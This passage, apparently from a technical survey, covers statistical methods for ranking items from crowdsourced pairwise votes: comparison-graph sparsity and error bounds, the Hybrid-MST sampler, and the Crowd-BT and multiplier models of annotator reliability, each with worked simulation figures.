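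| Design | Share of possible pairs compared | Equal weights | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, 1 vote each | 81% | 0.849 | 0.955 |
| 400 pairs, 10 votes each | 8% | 0.803 | 0.893 |
| 200 pairs, 20 votes each | 4% | 0.745 | 0.793 |

Both methods did worse as the graph became sparser, even though each compared pair had more votes. The average annotator was right two thirds of the time, so a majority of the 20 votes per pair in the sparsest design picks the better item about 91% of the time. The order of each compared pair was therefore fairly clear, and the difficulty was inferring the order of the other 96% of pairs from these comparisons.

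Some of the 100 items may have had no votes. If the 200 pairs were a uniform random sample, one or two items would typically appear in none of them, which is too few to explain the drop of almost six points between the second and third designs.

More accurate estimates of annotator reliability did not make up for comparing fewer distinct pairs. Crowd-BT's reliability estimates were most accurate in the sparsest design, where their correlation with the true values was 0.97, against 0.96 in the other two. But its advantage over equal weights was smallest there, at 4.8 percentage points, compared with 10.6 points when 4,000 pairs had one vote each. A heavier weight on the imaginary opponent raised Crowd-BT's accuracy to 0.810 in the sparsest design and lowered it to 0.936 in the densest, but did not change the order of the three designs.

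The simulation favours many distinct pairs for a reason that has little to do with bad annotators. Each simulated annotator has a fixed chance of being right, whether the two items are neighbours or at opposite ends of the scale. Repeated votes on a pair therefore show which item is better but not by how much, as in the extreme case of Pananjady and colleagues. Under the Bradley-Terry model, repeated votes also measure the gap between the items, so a sparse graph would probably lose less.

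It is also unclear how much of the drop, if any, is due to bad votes. Chen and colleagues varied crowd quality in the design with 400 pairs. Equal-weight accuracy was 0.882 when annotators were right 91% of the time on average, and 0.800 when they were right 67% of the time. That is a difference of about 8 points, compared with a gain of about 10 from spreading the weaker crowd's votes over 4,000 pairs instead of 200. Because they tested the better crowd only with 400 pairs, the results can't separate any extra damage that bad votes do on a sparse graph from the ordinary difficulty of ranking items with few links.

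### What the error bounds cover

Most theory about general comparison graphs uses either effective resistance or algebraic connectivity. Algebraic connectivity, also called the spectral gap, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each item's number of votes on the diagonal and minus the number of votes between each pair of items elsewhere. It is close to zero when few votes join two large parts of the graph.

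Algebraic connectivity can make a graph look much worse than it is. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that with many votes per link, the relative error in the items' strengths grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no method can do much better. For a chain of n items, this bound grows as √n, whereas an earlier bound based on the spectral gap grows as n². For a star, the new bound stays constant as items are added, while the earlier one grows as √n.

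These comparisons give each link the same number of votes, so graphs with more links get more votes in total. If the total is instead fixed at 4,000 votes on 100 nearly equal items, the variance of a gap is about 0.1 in a complete graph, at most 0.2 in a star, and 9.8 between the two ends of a chain. A star and a chain both have 99 links, so the precision of the ratings depends more on having short routes between items than on the number of links.

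The newest general result is by Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Apart from constants that depend on the range of the ratings, the error in the gap between any two items is, with high probability, at most

√(R log n) + (log n)² / λ₂.

Here R is the effective resistance between the two items, and λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity, which must grow faster than (log n)². The first term is specific to the pair, and the second is the same for every pair in the graph. Han and colleagues' bound avoids two limitations of other results. The bound in Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, gets worse when some items have far more opponents than others. Yanxi Chen's result, which also uses resistance, requires a further condition that is hard to check for an arbitrary graph.

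If nobody compares a pair more than once and the graph is well connected, the resistance between two items is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of comparisons the two items take part in. The precision of the estimated gap between their ratings then depends on how many comparisons each item gets, and hardly at all on which opponents it meets.

A comparison graph can give good ratings even if it links only similar items. Yanxi Chen considers n items arranged in a line, where people compare only those within r places of each other. Once r is of the order of √n (around 100 places for 10,000 items), the rating gap between two distant items is nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between neighbours.

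Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, use algebraic connectivity to measure how stable a least-squares rating method is. When there are few items, they recommend choosing pairs greedily at first, then sampling at random without repeats. When there are many, they recommend plain random sampling with repeats allowed, because it takes little computation and is easy to run in parallel.

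Extra votes can do harm even when they are honest. For maximum likelihood ratings, an extra honest vote can never raise the resistance between two items. But Rank Centrality's error bound relies on a different version of the spectral gap, which can fall when someone adds a link. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) studies an adversary who makes some comparisons more frequent. The same imbalance arises without an attacker when a project adds new items halfway through, because it will have too many comparisons among the old ones. The paper shows that weighting the links suitably can restore the usual guarantee if the graph is dense enough.

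All these error bounds assume that the votes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. Lee and colleagues' adversary changes which pairs people compare, but not how they vote. The bounds therefore cover the sampling error, which shrinks as votes accumulate, but not the lasting error caused by random or inverted votes. In the four-item tree above, the bounds would shrink towards zero while the fit still had A and B in the wrong order.

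The theory that includes bad voters mostly deals with random graphs. Suh and colleagues derive a requirement on the total number of votes, and halving the number of pairs while doubling the votes on each leaves that total the same. A sparser graph therefore neither weakens the adversaries nor helps them, as long as it stays well enough connected. The Rank Centrality failure that Datar and colleagues prove also occurs on sparse random graphs, where each item has only about log n opponents. The bad voters in that proof don't need to know which pairs are in the graph or how anyone else has voted.

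## Hybrid-MST: tolerating errors through the choice of pairs

The designs described so far use pairs chosen before voting begins. An active sampler instead uses the votes already collected to choose the next pair. Hybrid-MST, which Li and colleagues published in 2018, is an active sampler that gives every vote equal weight and does not model annotators. They wrote that its use of spanning trees "to some extent tolerates the malicious labeling from spammers", meaning people who give wrong or random answers.

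Hybrid-MST chooses pairs efficiently in experiments, including when every annotator makes the same share of mistakes, but the experiments don't show how well it works when some annotators are reliable and others always guess. Much of its efficiency may also come from something other than the trees.

### How the algorithm chooses pairs

Each round begins with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes so far. The fit gives a rating for each item and a variance for the gap between any two ratings. This variance is the effective resistance described above. To keep the ratings finite, Li and colleagues start with one imaginary win in each direction for every pair.

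The software then calculates each pair's expected information gain, which is how much one more vote would narrow down the gap on average. If p is the chance that the first item wins, the gain is

U = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)], where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

E is the average over the plausible gaps, which the method treats as normally distributed around the estimate. H measures uncertainty about a result in bits, from 0 when the result is certain to 1 when the odds are even. The first term is the current uncertainty about the next vote. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the exact gap were known, because people sometimes choose the weaker item.

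If two items have equal estimated ratings and the gap has a standard error of 1, a vote is expected to provide about 0.14 bits of information. With an estimated gap of 2 and the same standard error, this falls to 0.08 bits because the result is more predictable. With equal ratings and a standard error of 0.5, it is only 0.04 bits because earlier votes have already narrowed down the size of the gap. The formula therefore gives higher values to pairs with close estimated ratings and pairs with few votes.

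For the first n(n−1)/2 votes, the algorithm repeatedly selects the pair with the highest gain and collects one vote on it. This number of votes equals the number of pairs and is called a full round here, although some pairs may get several votes and others none.

After one full round, the algorithm switches to spanning trees, which connect all n items with n − 1 links and no loops. It gives each pair a weight of 1/U and finds the tree with the lowest total weight, the minimum spanning tree (MST) of the method's name. This tree also has the highest total gain. Annotators vote on all its n − 1 pairs, the software refits the ratings, and the new gains determine the next tree. With 60 items, the first 1,770 votes come one at a time and the rest in batches of 59.

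### Why trees might limit the effect of wrong votes

There is a plausible mechanism for the tolerance that Li and colleagues claim but don't derive. Suppose item A is level with D and 2 above B, and a careless vote lowers A's estimated rating by 1. A now appears to be 1 below D and 1 above B, so the two pairs look equally close. In fact, a vote between A and B gives less than half as much information about the gap in ratings as a vote between A and D. If people compare A with B, A will usually win and its rating will recover, but the correction uses up votes.

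When the algorithm chooses one pair at a time, a wrong vote can affect the next choice. A wrong vote within a tree can't change the other n − 2 pairs, because the algorithm has already fixed them, and every item, including A, gets at least one new vote. This protection lasts only for that batch, because the next tree depends on a fit that includes the wrong vote.

The trees also change, because a vote on a pair reduces the standard error of its gap and lowers the gain from asking about it again, so other pairs enter the next tree. A single tree has only enough links to connect all the items, so a wrong vote on one link shifts every gap across it. But the fit uses the votes from all the trees together, and these can form a much denser graph. Most of its links will probably join similar items, which is not a problem in itself if they reach far enough up and down the order.

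The preference for close pairs may help more than the trees do. On a nearly tied pair, a random vote looks much like a faithful one. Evenly spread bad votes also shrink small gaps by roughly the same factor, but they shrink large gaps unevenly, which reversed two items in the four-item tree. Any sampler that favours close pairs gets this benefit, whether or not it uses trees.

However, the gaps still shrink, and the formula treats random and faithful votes as equally informative. The calculated standard errors will therefore be too small, and the algorithm may move on from a pair too soon.

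Annotators can also make more mistakes on uncertain cases. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) reports this for classification, where annotators sort examples into categories. When examples were assigned to labellers at random, choosing the most uncertain examples to label produced worse classifiers than choosing them randomly, on every dataset in that comparison. The danger should be smaller for ratings because the Bradley-Terry model already assigns a higher probability to wins by the weaker item when a pair is close, but the model doesn't account for most annotators misjudging the same close pair in the same direction.

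### Trees against single pairs

The most direct test of the claim is the simulation that Li and colleagues used to decide when to switch to trees. They simulated 10, 16, 20 and 40 items, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of votes inverted, and ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times. The true scores were spread between 1 and 5. In each comparison, they added random noise to both scores and gave the vote to the item with the higher result, unless that vote was inverted.

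Both selection rules used a Bradley-Terry fit, so the test compares ways of choosing pairs. Single pairs generally did better before one full round and trees did better afterwards, especially when many votes were inverted. This supports the claim, but Li and colleagues report the direction of the difference without its size. They also included no condition without inverted votes, so we can't tell how much of the trees' advantage depends on mistakes.

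Some of the benefit of using trees probably has nothing to do with bad annotators. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, tested a different sampler, ASAP, with and without trees, in a simulation that had no bad annotators. Without trees, ASAP tended to compare some items far more often than others, and its results suffered as votes accumulated. Trees improved the results by spreading the votes more evenly. An even spread may be more valuable still when votes are unreliable.

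No choice of pairs can make up for the information lost when votes are wrong. With 40% of votes inverted, the margin on every pair shrinks to a fifth, and it takes 25 times as many votes to separate two nearly equal items. Changing the pairs doesn't alter that factor if the share of inverted votes is the same on every pair.

The switch to trees also comes late for large projects. Li and colleagues say that a large crowdsourcing project can easily collect a full round of votes, but Mikhailiuk and colleagues say that large real datasets barely reach one. The reading-difficulty and face-age datasets both have far fewer votes than possible pairs, so neither project would have switched under the published rule. A project could use trees from the start, as ASAP does, but Li and colleagues found that their own trees generally did worse than single pairs that early.

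### What the batches save in time

Choosing pairs in batches takes much less computing time per pair. For 100 items, Li and colleagues report 30 milliseconds per pair for the tree phase, 3,007 for their own single-pair phase, and 3,033 for Crowd-BT's active sampler. The tree phase is faster because it spreads one calculation of about three seconds over 99 pairs. Hodge-active, a one-at-a-time sampler based on the least-squares HodgeRank method, takes only 0.65 milliseconds per pair.

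The larger saving comes from letting people work in parallel. Li and colleagues allow 15 seconds for an annotator to view two videos and vote. If 99 people each judge one pair from the tree, the batch takes about 18 seconds. One person judging all 99 pairs would take 1,488 seconds, about the same as the 1,485 seconds with Hodge-active.

In the published reviews of Li and colleagues' paper, one referee noted that the first phase doesn't seem to run in batches. For 100 items, that phase has 4,950 votes, which would take about 25 hours at 18 seconds each. None of the three referees asked about the method's tolerance of spammers.

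Parallel work also affects how a spammer's votes enter the data. If one person answers a whole tree, a spammer can spoil every vote in the batch that the next tree depends on. If many people each answer a few links, the bad votes are mixed with good ones, though their overall share may be the same. None of the simulations compares these two ways of assigning the work.

### Sixty items with one vote in ten inverted

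In their main simulation, Li and colleagues compared Hybrid-MST with other methods on 60 items, where each vote had a 10% chance of being inverted. Their benchmark was the full design, in which 15 annotators each judge all 1,770 pairs, for a total of 26,550 votes. The table shows how many fewer votes each active method needed to match the full design on each measure.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Linear correlation | Root-mean-square error |
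|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MST | 77.1% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Hodge-active | 84.6% | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| Crowd-BT | 78.4% | No saving | No saving |

Hybrid-MST needed 6,667 votes on the two rating measures, from 1,770 single comparisons and 83 trees. Hodge-active was better for rankings when votes were scarce, and slightly better for ratings during the first two or three full rounds. Li and colleagues recommend Hodge-active for projects that have small budgets and need only a ranking.

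These savings in votes measure efficiency more than tolerance of errors. The full design had the same 10% of inverted votes, so a method that matches it reaches the same accuracy with fewer votes from an equally unreliable crowd. A test of tolerance would measure how quickly each method loses accuracy as the share of bad votes rises.

The comparison with Crowd-BT is also less informative than it looks, because every simulated annotator made mistakes at the same rate and Crowd-BT had no differences between them to learn. It still had to estimate each annotator's reliability, yet it matched Hybrid-MST's saving for rankings. It could have benefited from those estimates if four fifths of the annotators had been careful and the rest had guessed.

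For Hybrid-MST, the uniform error rate is a reasonable substitute for some kinds of spam. Inverting 10% of votes has the same expected effect on the totals as making 20% of them random. An equal-weight fit uses only those totals, so it makes little difference whether everyone is occasionally wrong or one person in five always guesses, provided the guesses are spread evenly over the pairs. The simulation is therefore some evidence that Hybrid-MST can work with 20% random annotators. It can't show whether Crowd-BT would do better with the same crowd, and it doesn't cover targeted voters.

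Hybrid-MST and Crowd-BT differ both in how they choose pairs and in how they turn votes into ratings, so the simulation doesn't show which difference mattered. Separating the two would require an experiment that collects votes using each method's choice of pairs, then fits each set of votes twice, once with equal weights and once with Crowd-BT's reliability model.

### Real votes on videos and images

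Li and colleagues also ran the samplers 100 times on each of two existing sets of human votes. The video set has 38,400 votes from 209 annotators on 10 source videos, each with 16 distorted versions. The image set has 43,266 votes from 328 annotators on 15 source images, also with 16 versions each.

Hybrid-MST had the best linear correlation and root-mean-square error on both. Hodge-active was slightly ahead on Kendall's tau when there were few votes, but Hybrid-MST caught up with or overtook it as votes accumulated, and both methods beat Crowd-BT. Li and colleagues describe this as greater robustness to noisy votes.

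The true quality of these videos and images is unknown, so Li and colleagues treated the ratings from all the votes, including the bad ones, as the truth. If random votes have shrunk a gap of 2 to 1.42, a method that discounts the spammers and correctly finds 2 scores worse than one that finds 1.42. The test measures how quickly a method reproduces the result of the full dataset, which is useful for saving votes but can't show whether the method corrects for bad ones.

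The data would allow a better test. The video annotators cast about 184 votes each on average, which is usually enough to identify those who guess. Researchers could add simulated spammers to the real votes and check how far each method's ratings move.

Shejole and colleagues added spammers to the face-age and reading-difficulty data to test methods of fitting ratings, but they didn't test samplers. Plain Bradley-Terry ratings lost a lot of accuracy, while Crowd-BT's stayed accurate. Hybrid-MST also ends with a plain Bradley-Terry fit. Its choice of pairs might reduce the loss of accuracy, but no published test of Hybrid-MST has added spammers in this way.

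### Later comparisons of samplers

Later tests fit the votes from every sampler with the same method, which isolates the effect of the choice of pairs. They also leave Crowd-BT's reliability estimates out of the final ratings, so they don't show whether such estimates improve a fit.

ASAP, which shares an author with Hybrid-MST, calculates how either result for a candidate pair would change all the ratings, whereas Hybrid-MST considers only the gap between the two items. To save time, ASAP mostly skips pairs with an obvious winner. In simulations by Mikhailiuk and colleagues with 200 items, ASAP needed 7,065 votes to reach a root-mean-square error of 0.15, while Hybrid-MST needed 10,550. Both totals are below one full round of 19,900 votes, so under its published rule Hybrid-MST would not yet have switched to trees.

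*Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) compares ways of choosing pairs when some votes are wrong. Mohammadi and Ascenso simulated 16 versions of one image and inverted 10% of the votes, the only error rate they tried. They also used real video and image data. Hodge-active, ASAP and Hybrid-MST generally did better than Crowd-BT, random sampling and a tournament-style design. Hodge-active was clearly the best on the simulated data with inverted votes. It chooses one pair at a time, so trees are evidently not essential for coping with this level of error, although results from a single simulated image are noisy.

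Hybrid-MST has done better on real crowd votes on images. In *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023) found that it came second on linear correlation, well ahead of Crowd-BT and behind only a method that used image-quality software to predict some of the votes. In *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment*, Mohammadi and Ascenso (2024) give figures for similar data, with budgets as a share of the full 15-annotator design.

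| Sampler | Linear correlation, 5% of votes | Linear correlation, 10% | Linear correlation, 50% | Rank correlation, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MST | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| ASAP | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Hodge-active | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Random pairs | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Here Hybrid-MST beats ASAP, whereas Mikhailiuk and colleagues found the reverse. This may be partly because the two teams fitted the final ratings differently. As before, the reference ratings come from the full set of votes.

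Hybrid-MST is already well ahead at 5% of the full design. That is 90 votes per source image, less than one full round of its 120 pairs. If Mohammadi and Ascenso kept the algorithm's published switch from single pairs to trees after one full round, it had not yet used any trees, and its lead came from how it chooses single pairs.

Mohammadi and Ascenso also point out that all these samplers choose pairs based on earlier votes, so malicious annotators can make the sampling inefficient as well as distort the ratings. They recommend choosing the pairs before the test begins, as their own method does. Spammers then can't affect which pairs people see, although their votes still count in the final fit. Mohammadi and Ascenso don't measure how much malicious annotators harm any of the samplers.

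### The same group's later work

*Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a new version of Hybrid-MST that starts from existing scores and lets people's opinions vary more about some items than others. In a simulation with 60 items and no inverted votes, the rank correlation between this version's scores and the true scores levelled off at about 0.97, while the version based on Bradley-Terry never got above 0.90. The new model attributes the extra variation to the items and has no reliability parameter for annotators.

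Four of the five people who wrote Hybrid-MST also modelled annotators in another paper, *GPM* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2020). *GPM* gives each person a probability of answering seriously and treats the remaining answers as random. It takes category labels and scores on a scale. They tested it on simulated annotators, 20% of whom were spammers, meaning they answered seriously less than half the time.

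GPM identified spammers well. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed spammers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 when the careless answers were random, 0.95 when they were inverted, and 0.91 when each person kept repeating one answer. GPM estimated how reliable each person was less well. Its estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.92 for random answers, but only 0.73 for inverted ones and 0.58 for repeated ones.

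In another simulation with 20% spammers, GPM with 20 labels per item was as accurate as using 40 labels per item without adjustment. The team left pairwise comparisons for future work.

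## Crowd-BT and later models that estimate each annotator's reliability

If most annotators are trustworthy, Crowd-BT can estimate each annotator's reliability from the same votes it uses for the ratings, without test questions. If most aren't, it can produce a precise but reversed ranking, and the error can't be detected from the votes alone. Later models also estimate reliability, but they describe unreliable annotators differently, as not looking at the items, seeing them less clearly, or favouring one side of the screen.

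### How reliability enters the formula

Each annotator has a reliability h between 0 and 1. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that item i beats item j, then

P(annotator picks i) = h p + (1 − h)(1 − p).

Chen and colleagues define h as the probability that the annotator agrees with the true preference, which in their formula is a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator with h = 1 therefore follows that model exactly and still sometimes picks the weaker item.

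The formula equals 1/2 + (2h − 1)(p − 1/2). This is the earlier mixture formula with c = 2h − 1, except that each annotator now has their own c. An annotator who guesses on 20% of votes and one who inverts 10% of votes both have h = 0.9.

When h = 0.5, the probability is 1/2 whatever the ratings are. Changing the ratings can't make these votes more probable, so the votes don't affect the fit. When h = 0, the probability is 1 − p, which is the chance that a faithful annotator would pick j. The model therefore counts a vote for i as a faithful vote for j.

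Between these values, votes count partially. On a nearly tied pair, a vote from someone with h = 0.75 affects the ratings half as much as a faithful vote. The reduction is larger when the vote goes against a clear favourite, because it is then more likely to be a slip than a real preference.

### Fitting ratings and reliabilities together

The fit maximises the total log probability of the votes plus a term that keeps ratings finite. This term covers extra votes involving the imaginary opponent, which Chen and colleagues call a virtual item. They treat these votes as a perfect annotator's and give them weight λ. Fixing the virtual item's rating also sets the zero point of the scale.

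The software then alternates between ratings and reliabilities:

1. Set every h to 1 and fit the ratings. This is ordinary equal-weight Bradley-Terry.
2. Hold the ratings fixed and find the h between 0 and 1 that makes each annotator's own votes most probable.
3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and fit the ratings again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose every compared pair has a true gap of 2, four fifths of the annotators are faithful, the rest guess, and everyone casts many votes. Step 1 estimates the gap as 1.42, which implies that a faithful annotator picks the favourite 80% of the time. The faithful annotators actually pick it 88% of the time, so their h stays at its maximum of 1. The guessers pick it half the time and get h = 0.5. In step 3 only the faithful annotators' votes affect the estimated gap, which becomes 2.

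The fit reached the right gap partly because of its starting point. A gap of 4 with the faithful annotators at h = 0.895 also predicts that they pick the favourite 88% of the time, so it fits these votes equally well. A small gap is hard to tell from a larger one with some bad votes mixed in, so Crowd-BT is better at identifying the less reliable annotators than at measuring how reliable the crowd is as a whole.

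Starting values also matter because the objective can have several peaks, and the alternating steps climb whichever one is nearest. If every annotator's reliability starts at 0.5, the votes have no effect on the ratings, which never move. Chen and colleagues recommend starting everyone at 1 when the average annotator is better than a guesser, and otherwise starting each annotator at the share of known-answer questions that the person got right.

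As a substitute for expert answers, they also suggest treating a pair as known if more than 10 people judged it and at least 90% of them agreed. This assumes that large majorities are right, so it can't help if most annotators invert their votes.

### The mirror solution

If an annotator has h = 0.9 and two items have a gap of 2, the model predicts that the annotator picks the higher-rated item 80% of the time. Reversing the ratings, so the gap is −2, and changing h to 0.1 leaves the predicted probability of picking that item at 80%.

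Reversing all the ratings and replacing every h with 1 − h leaves the probability of the whole dataset unchanged. The votes therefore fit a mostly honest crowd and a mostly inverting one equally well, and collecting more votes can't distinguish them. The virtual item doesn't help either, because it wins and loses equally often against every item.

The votes alone cannot determine the direction of the ratings. Starting every h at 1 makes the first set of ratings follow the majority, which is right only if the majority is trustworthy. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* that their starting values rely on the same assumption.

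The problem also arises when annotators label single items. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) studies questions with two possible answers and assumes that the average annotator does better than guessing and that at least three annotators aren't guessing. If only two aren't guessing, we can estimate how often they agree but not which of them is more accurate. Two people who agree 68% of the time could each be right 80% of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 68% of the time.

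A few questions with known answers are enough to rule out the mirror solution. Five answers give little information about any one person's reliability, but if 100 people each answer five questions, the 500 answers usually show whether the crowd is right more often than wrong.

### The 2013 simulation

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 items and 100 annotators, with 10 votes on each of 400 random pairs. They drew the annotators' reliabilities from six distributions with different means. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

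| Mean reliability | Equal weights | Crowd-BT, started at h = 1 | Crowd-BT, started from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.83 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

In the first three crowds, estimating reliability helps more when annotators differ more. The earlier rule for nearly tied pairs, which compares the average squared c with the square of the average c, gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. By that rule, knowing each annotator's reliability exactly would save about 4% of the votes in the first crowd, 15% in the second and two thirds in the third. Crowd-BT's advantage over equal weights also grows across the three crowds, from 1.7 to 2.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

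Differences of a point or two may be chance. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, but equal weights did slightly better with the second crowd than with the more reliable first one. Crowd-BT also scored 0.869 in the third row but 0.894 with the same settings in the simulation that varied the number of pairs.

In the fourth crowd, each annotator who is right 80% of the time is likely to be matched by another who is right 20% of the time. If their votes are weighted equally, they cancel out, so equal weighting does little better than a coin flip. Crowd-BT can use both kinds of annotator because it reverses the votes of those who are usually wrong.

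However, the 0.849 for the start at 1 must be partly luck. This crowd is symmetric, so a dataset with every vote reversed is just as likely, and Crowd-BT would then return the reversed ranking. Over many repetitions, the average accuracy from this start would have to be 0.5, with roughly half the runs near 0.85 and half near 0.15. Only the start from known answers can get the direction right consistently.

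The last two rows show the mirror solution, in which Crowd-BT correctly identifies which annotators agree with each other but treats the wrong group as reliable. At a mean reliability of 0.33, its accuracy is 0.109, worse than with equal weights, but reversing its ranking would give 0.891, almost the same as the 0.897 it reaches when started from known answers. At a mean reliability of 0.17, the reversed ranking would score 0.878, the same as the known-answer start.

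The simulated annotators' fixed error rates suit Crowd-BT, because its formula also gives each annotator a nearly constant error rate on pairs with large score gaps. The model would fit people less well if they made most of their mistakes on hard pairs.

### Reading-difficulty votes

The gain was much smaller on real data. On the 12,728 reading-difficulty votes, equal weights ordered 68.0% of document pairs correctly and Crowd-BT ordered 69.6% correctly, with λ at 0.5. These figures correspond to Kendall's tau values of roughly 0.36 and 0.39. The advantage was about the same for λ between 0.1 and 1, and fell to 0.6 percentage points when λ was 50.

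Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the ratings lowered accuracy to 67.0%. Majority voting treats a 3–2 split the same as a 5–0 split, so it discards information about the size of the gap.

Chen and colleagues say that the annotators on this task were known to be fairly good, which left less to correct. Crowd-BT estimated that about half were perfectly reliable, but the other half were not necessarily careless. Even if every annotator were faithful, about half would by chance agree with the ratings more often than the model predicts, and their reliability estimates would stop at the cap of 1.

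### Choosing the annotator as well as the pair

The 2013 paper also includes the active sampler that later studies compared with Hybrid-MST. The sampler keeps a normal distribution for each item's rating and a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, for each annotator's reliability. Before each vote, it searches for the combination of two items and an annotator expected to give the most information. An adjustable weight sets how much information about the annotator counts relative to information about the items.

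With that weight at zero, accuracy in a simulation rose quickly and then fell, because the sampler had sent many pairs to bad annotators without identifying them as bad. A weight of 5 worked much better. On the reading-difficulty data, the sampler with this weight needed 1,400 votes to reach 98% of the best accuracy, while random selection needed 7,250.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that about 3% of the votes were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. The best accuracy was 0.684, so 90% of it is about 0.616. Since guessing gives 0.5, that is only about 63% of the way from guessing to the best result.

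The sampler also has a large space to search. With 624 annotators and 491 documents, each vote has about 75 million possible combinations of an annotator and a pair of documents. The method requires the project to choose who answers next, which is difficult when crowd workers come and go.

### Reliability as a multiplier on the rating gap

Many later models multiply the gap by a reliability m instead of mixing true and reversed preferences:

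P(annotator picks i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

Jin and colleagues call this the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model. In this model, annotators perceive each item's rating with some random error, and a larger m means a smaller error. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the heterogeneous Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, evaluated at m(rᵢ − rⱼ)/√2.

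An annotator with m = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with m = 0 guesses, and one with m = −1 inverts the preferences. Volkovs and Zemel published a related model in 2012, in which annotators differ in how noisy their votes are. Chen and colleagues objected that it couldn't tell random annotators from inverting ones. Allowing m to be negative removes that objection. Jin and colleagues also point out that, unlike Crowd-BT's formula, the multiplier extends naturally to rankings of three or more items.

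The mirror solution remains, because changing the sign of every rating and every m leaves the products unchanged. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) fix the sign by assumption in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, requiring every m to be positive. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* uses the same convention for AI judges. It warns that m measures how strongly a judge follows the model's inferred ranking, rather than whether the judge is correct.

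Doubling all the ratings and halving every multiplier m leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale by convention. One option Xie and colleagues give is to set the average m to 1.

This can bring back the compression that the model was meant to remove. Suppose 80% of annotators have a true m of 1 and the rest guess, with an m of 0. The average is 0.8, so the convention raises the faithful annotators' m to 1.25 and shrinks every rating gap to 0.8 of its true size. A gap of 2 becomes 1.6. The order is still correct, and multiplying 1.6 by 1.25 recovers the true gap and so the right win probability for a faithful annotator, but anyone who reads the ratings alone will underestimate the gaps.

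Jin and colleagues fit the model by improving the ratings and the multipliers in turn, in small steps, with every m starting at 1. They prove that the estimates approach the true values, apart from sampling error, if they start close enough to them. They don't show how to guarantee such a start.

Shejole and colleagues use a faster method called BoRaEM, which starts every m at 0.8. In each round it gives every vote a weight κ, which is 1/4 for an even pair and smaller when the predicted result is more certain. With these weights, each update has an exact solution. If d is the winner's rating minus the loser's for each of an annotator's votes, the new multiplier is

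m = Σd / (2 Σκd²).

A set of linear equations then gives the new ratings, and the software rescales them so that their root-mean-square size is 1.

BoRaEM also pulls each multiplier towards 0, which matters most for annotators who have cast few votes. If an annotator picks the favourite in four out of five pairs, each with a gap of 2, the estimate is 0.69 without the pull and 0.54 with it. For an annotator who picks the favourite in 32 out of 40 such pairs, the estimate with the pull is 0.67.

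Shejole and colleagues prove that any solution of an update step is close to the best one for that step, but their proof assumes conditions that real data rarely meet. The ratings must lie within 0.1 of zero, so no item is expected to beat another more than 55% of the time. The number of votes must also grow in proportion to the number of annotators times the number of items. For the face-age data, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 votes.

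There is some evidence that multipliers estimated without known answers reflect annotators' real quality. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fitted such a model to AI judges of text summaries, and the multipliers correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge's own ranking matched human judgements.

### The same annotator on an easy pair and a hard pair

The two formulas give the same results for faithful annotators, guessers and people who invert every vote, but different results for everyone in between. The table shows how often an annotator picks the better item when the true gap is 0.5 (a hard pair) and when it is 4 (an easy pair).

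| Annotator | Hard pair | Easy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 62.2% | 98.2% |
| Mixture, h = 0.9 | 59.8% | 88.6% |
| Multiplier, m = 0.8 | 59.9% | 96.1% |
| Multiplier, m = 0.51 | 56.4% | 88.6% |

The mixture with h = 0.9 describes someone who judges properly 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. Half of those guesses are wrong however easy the pair is, so this person gets more than one easy pair in ten wrong. The multiplier of 0.8 describes someone who judges every pair but sees the difference less clearly. The two people have almost the same error rate on the hard pair, but the second makes only a third as many mistakes on the easy one.

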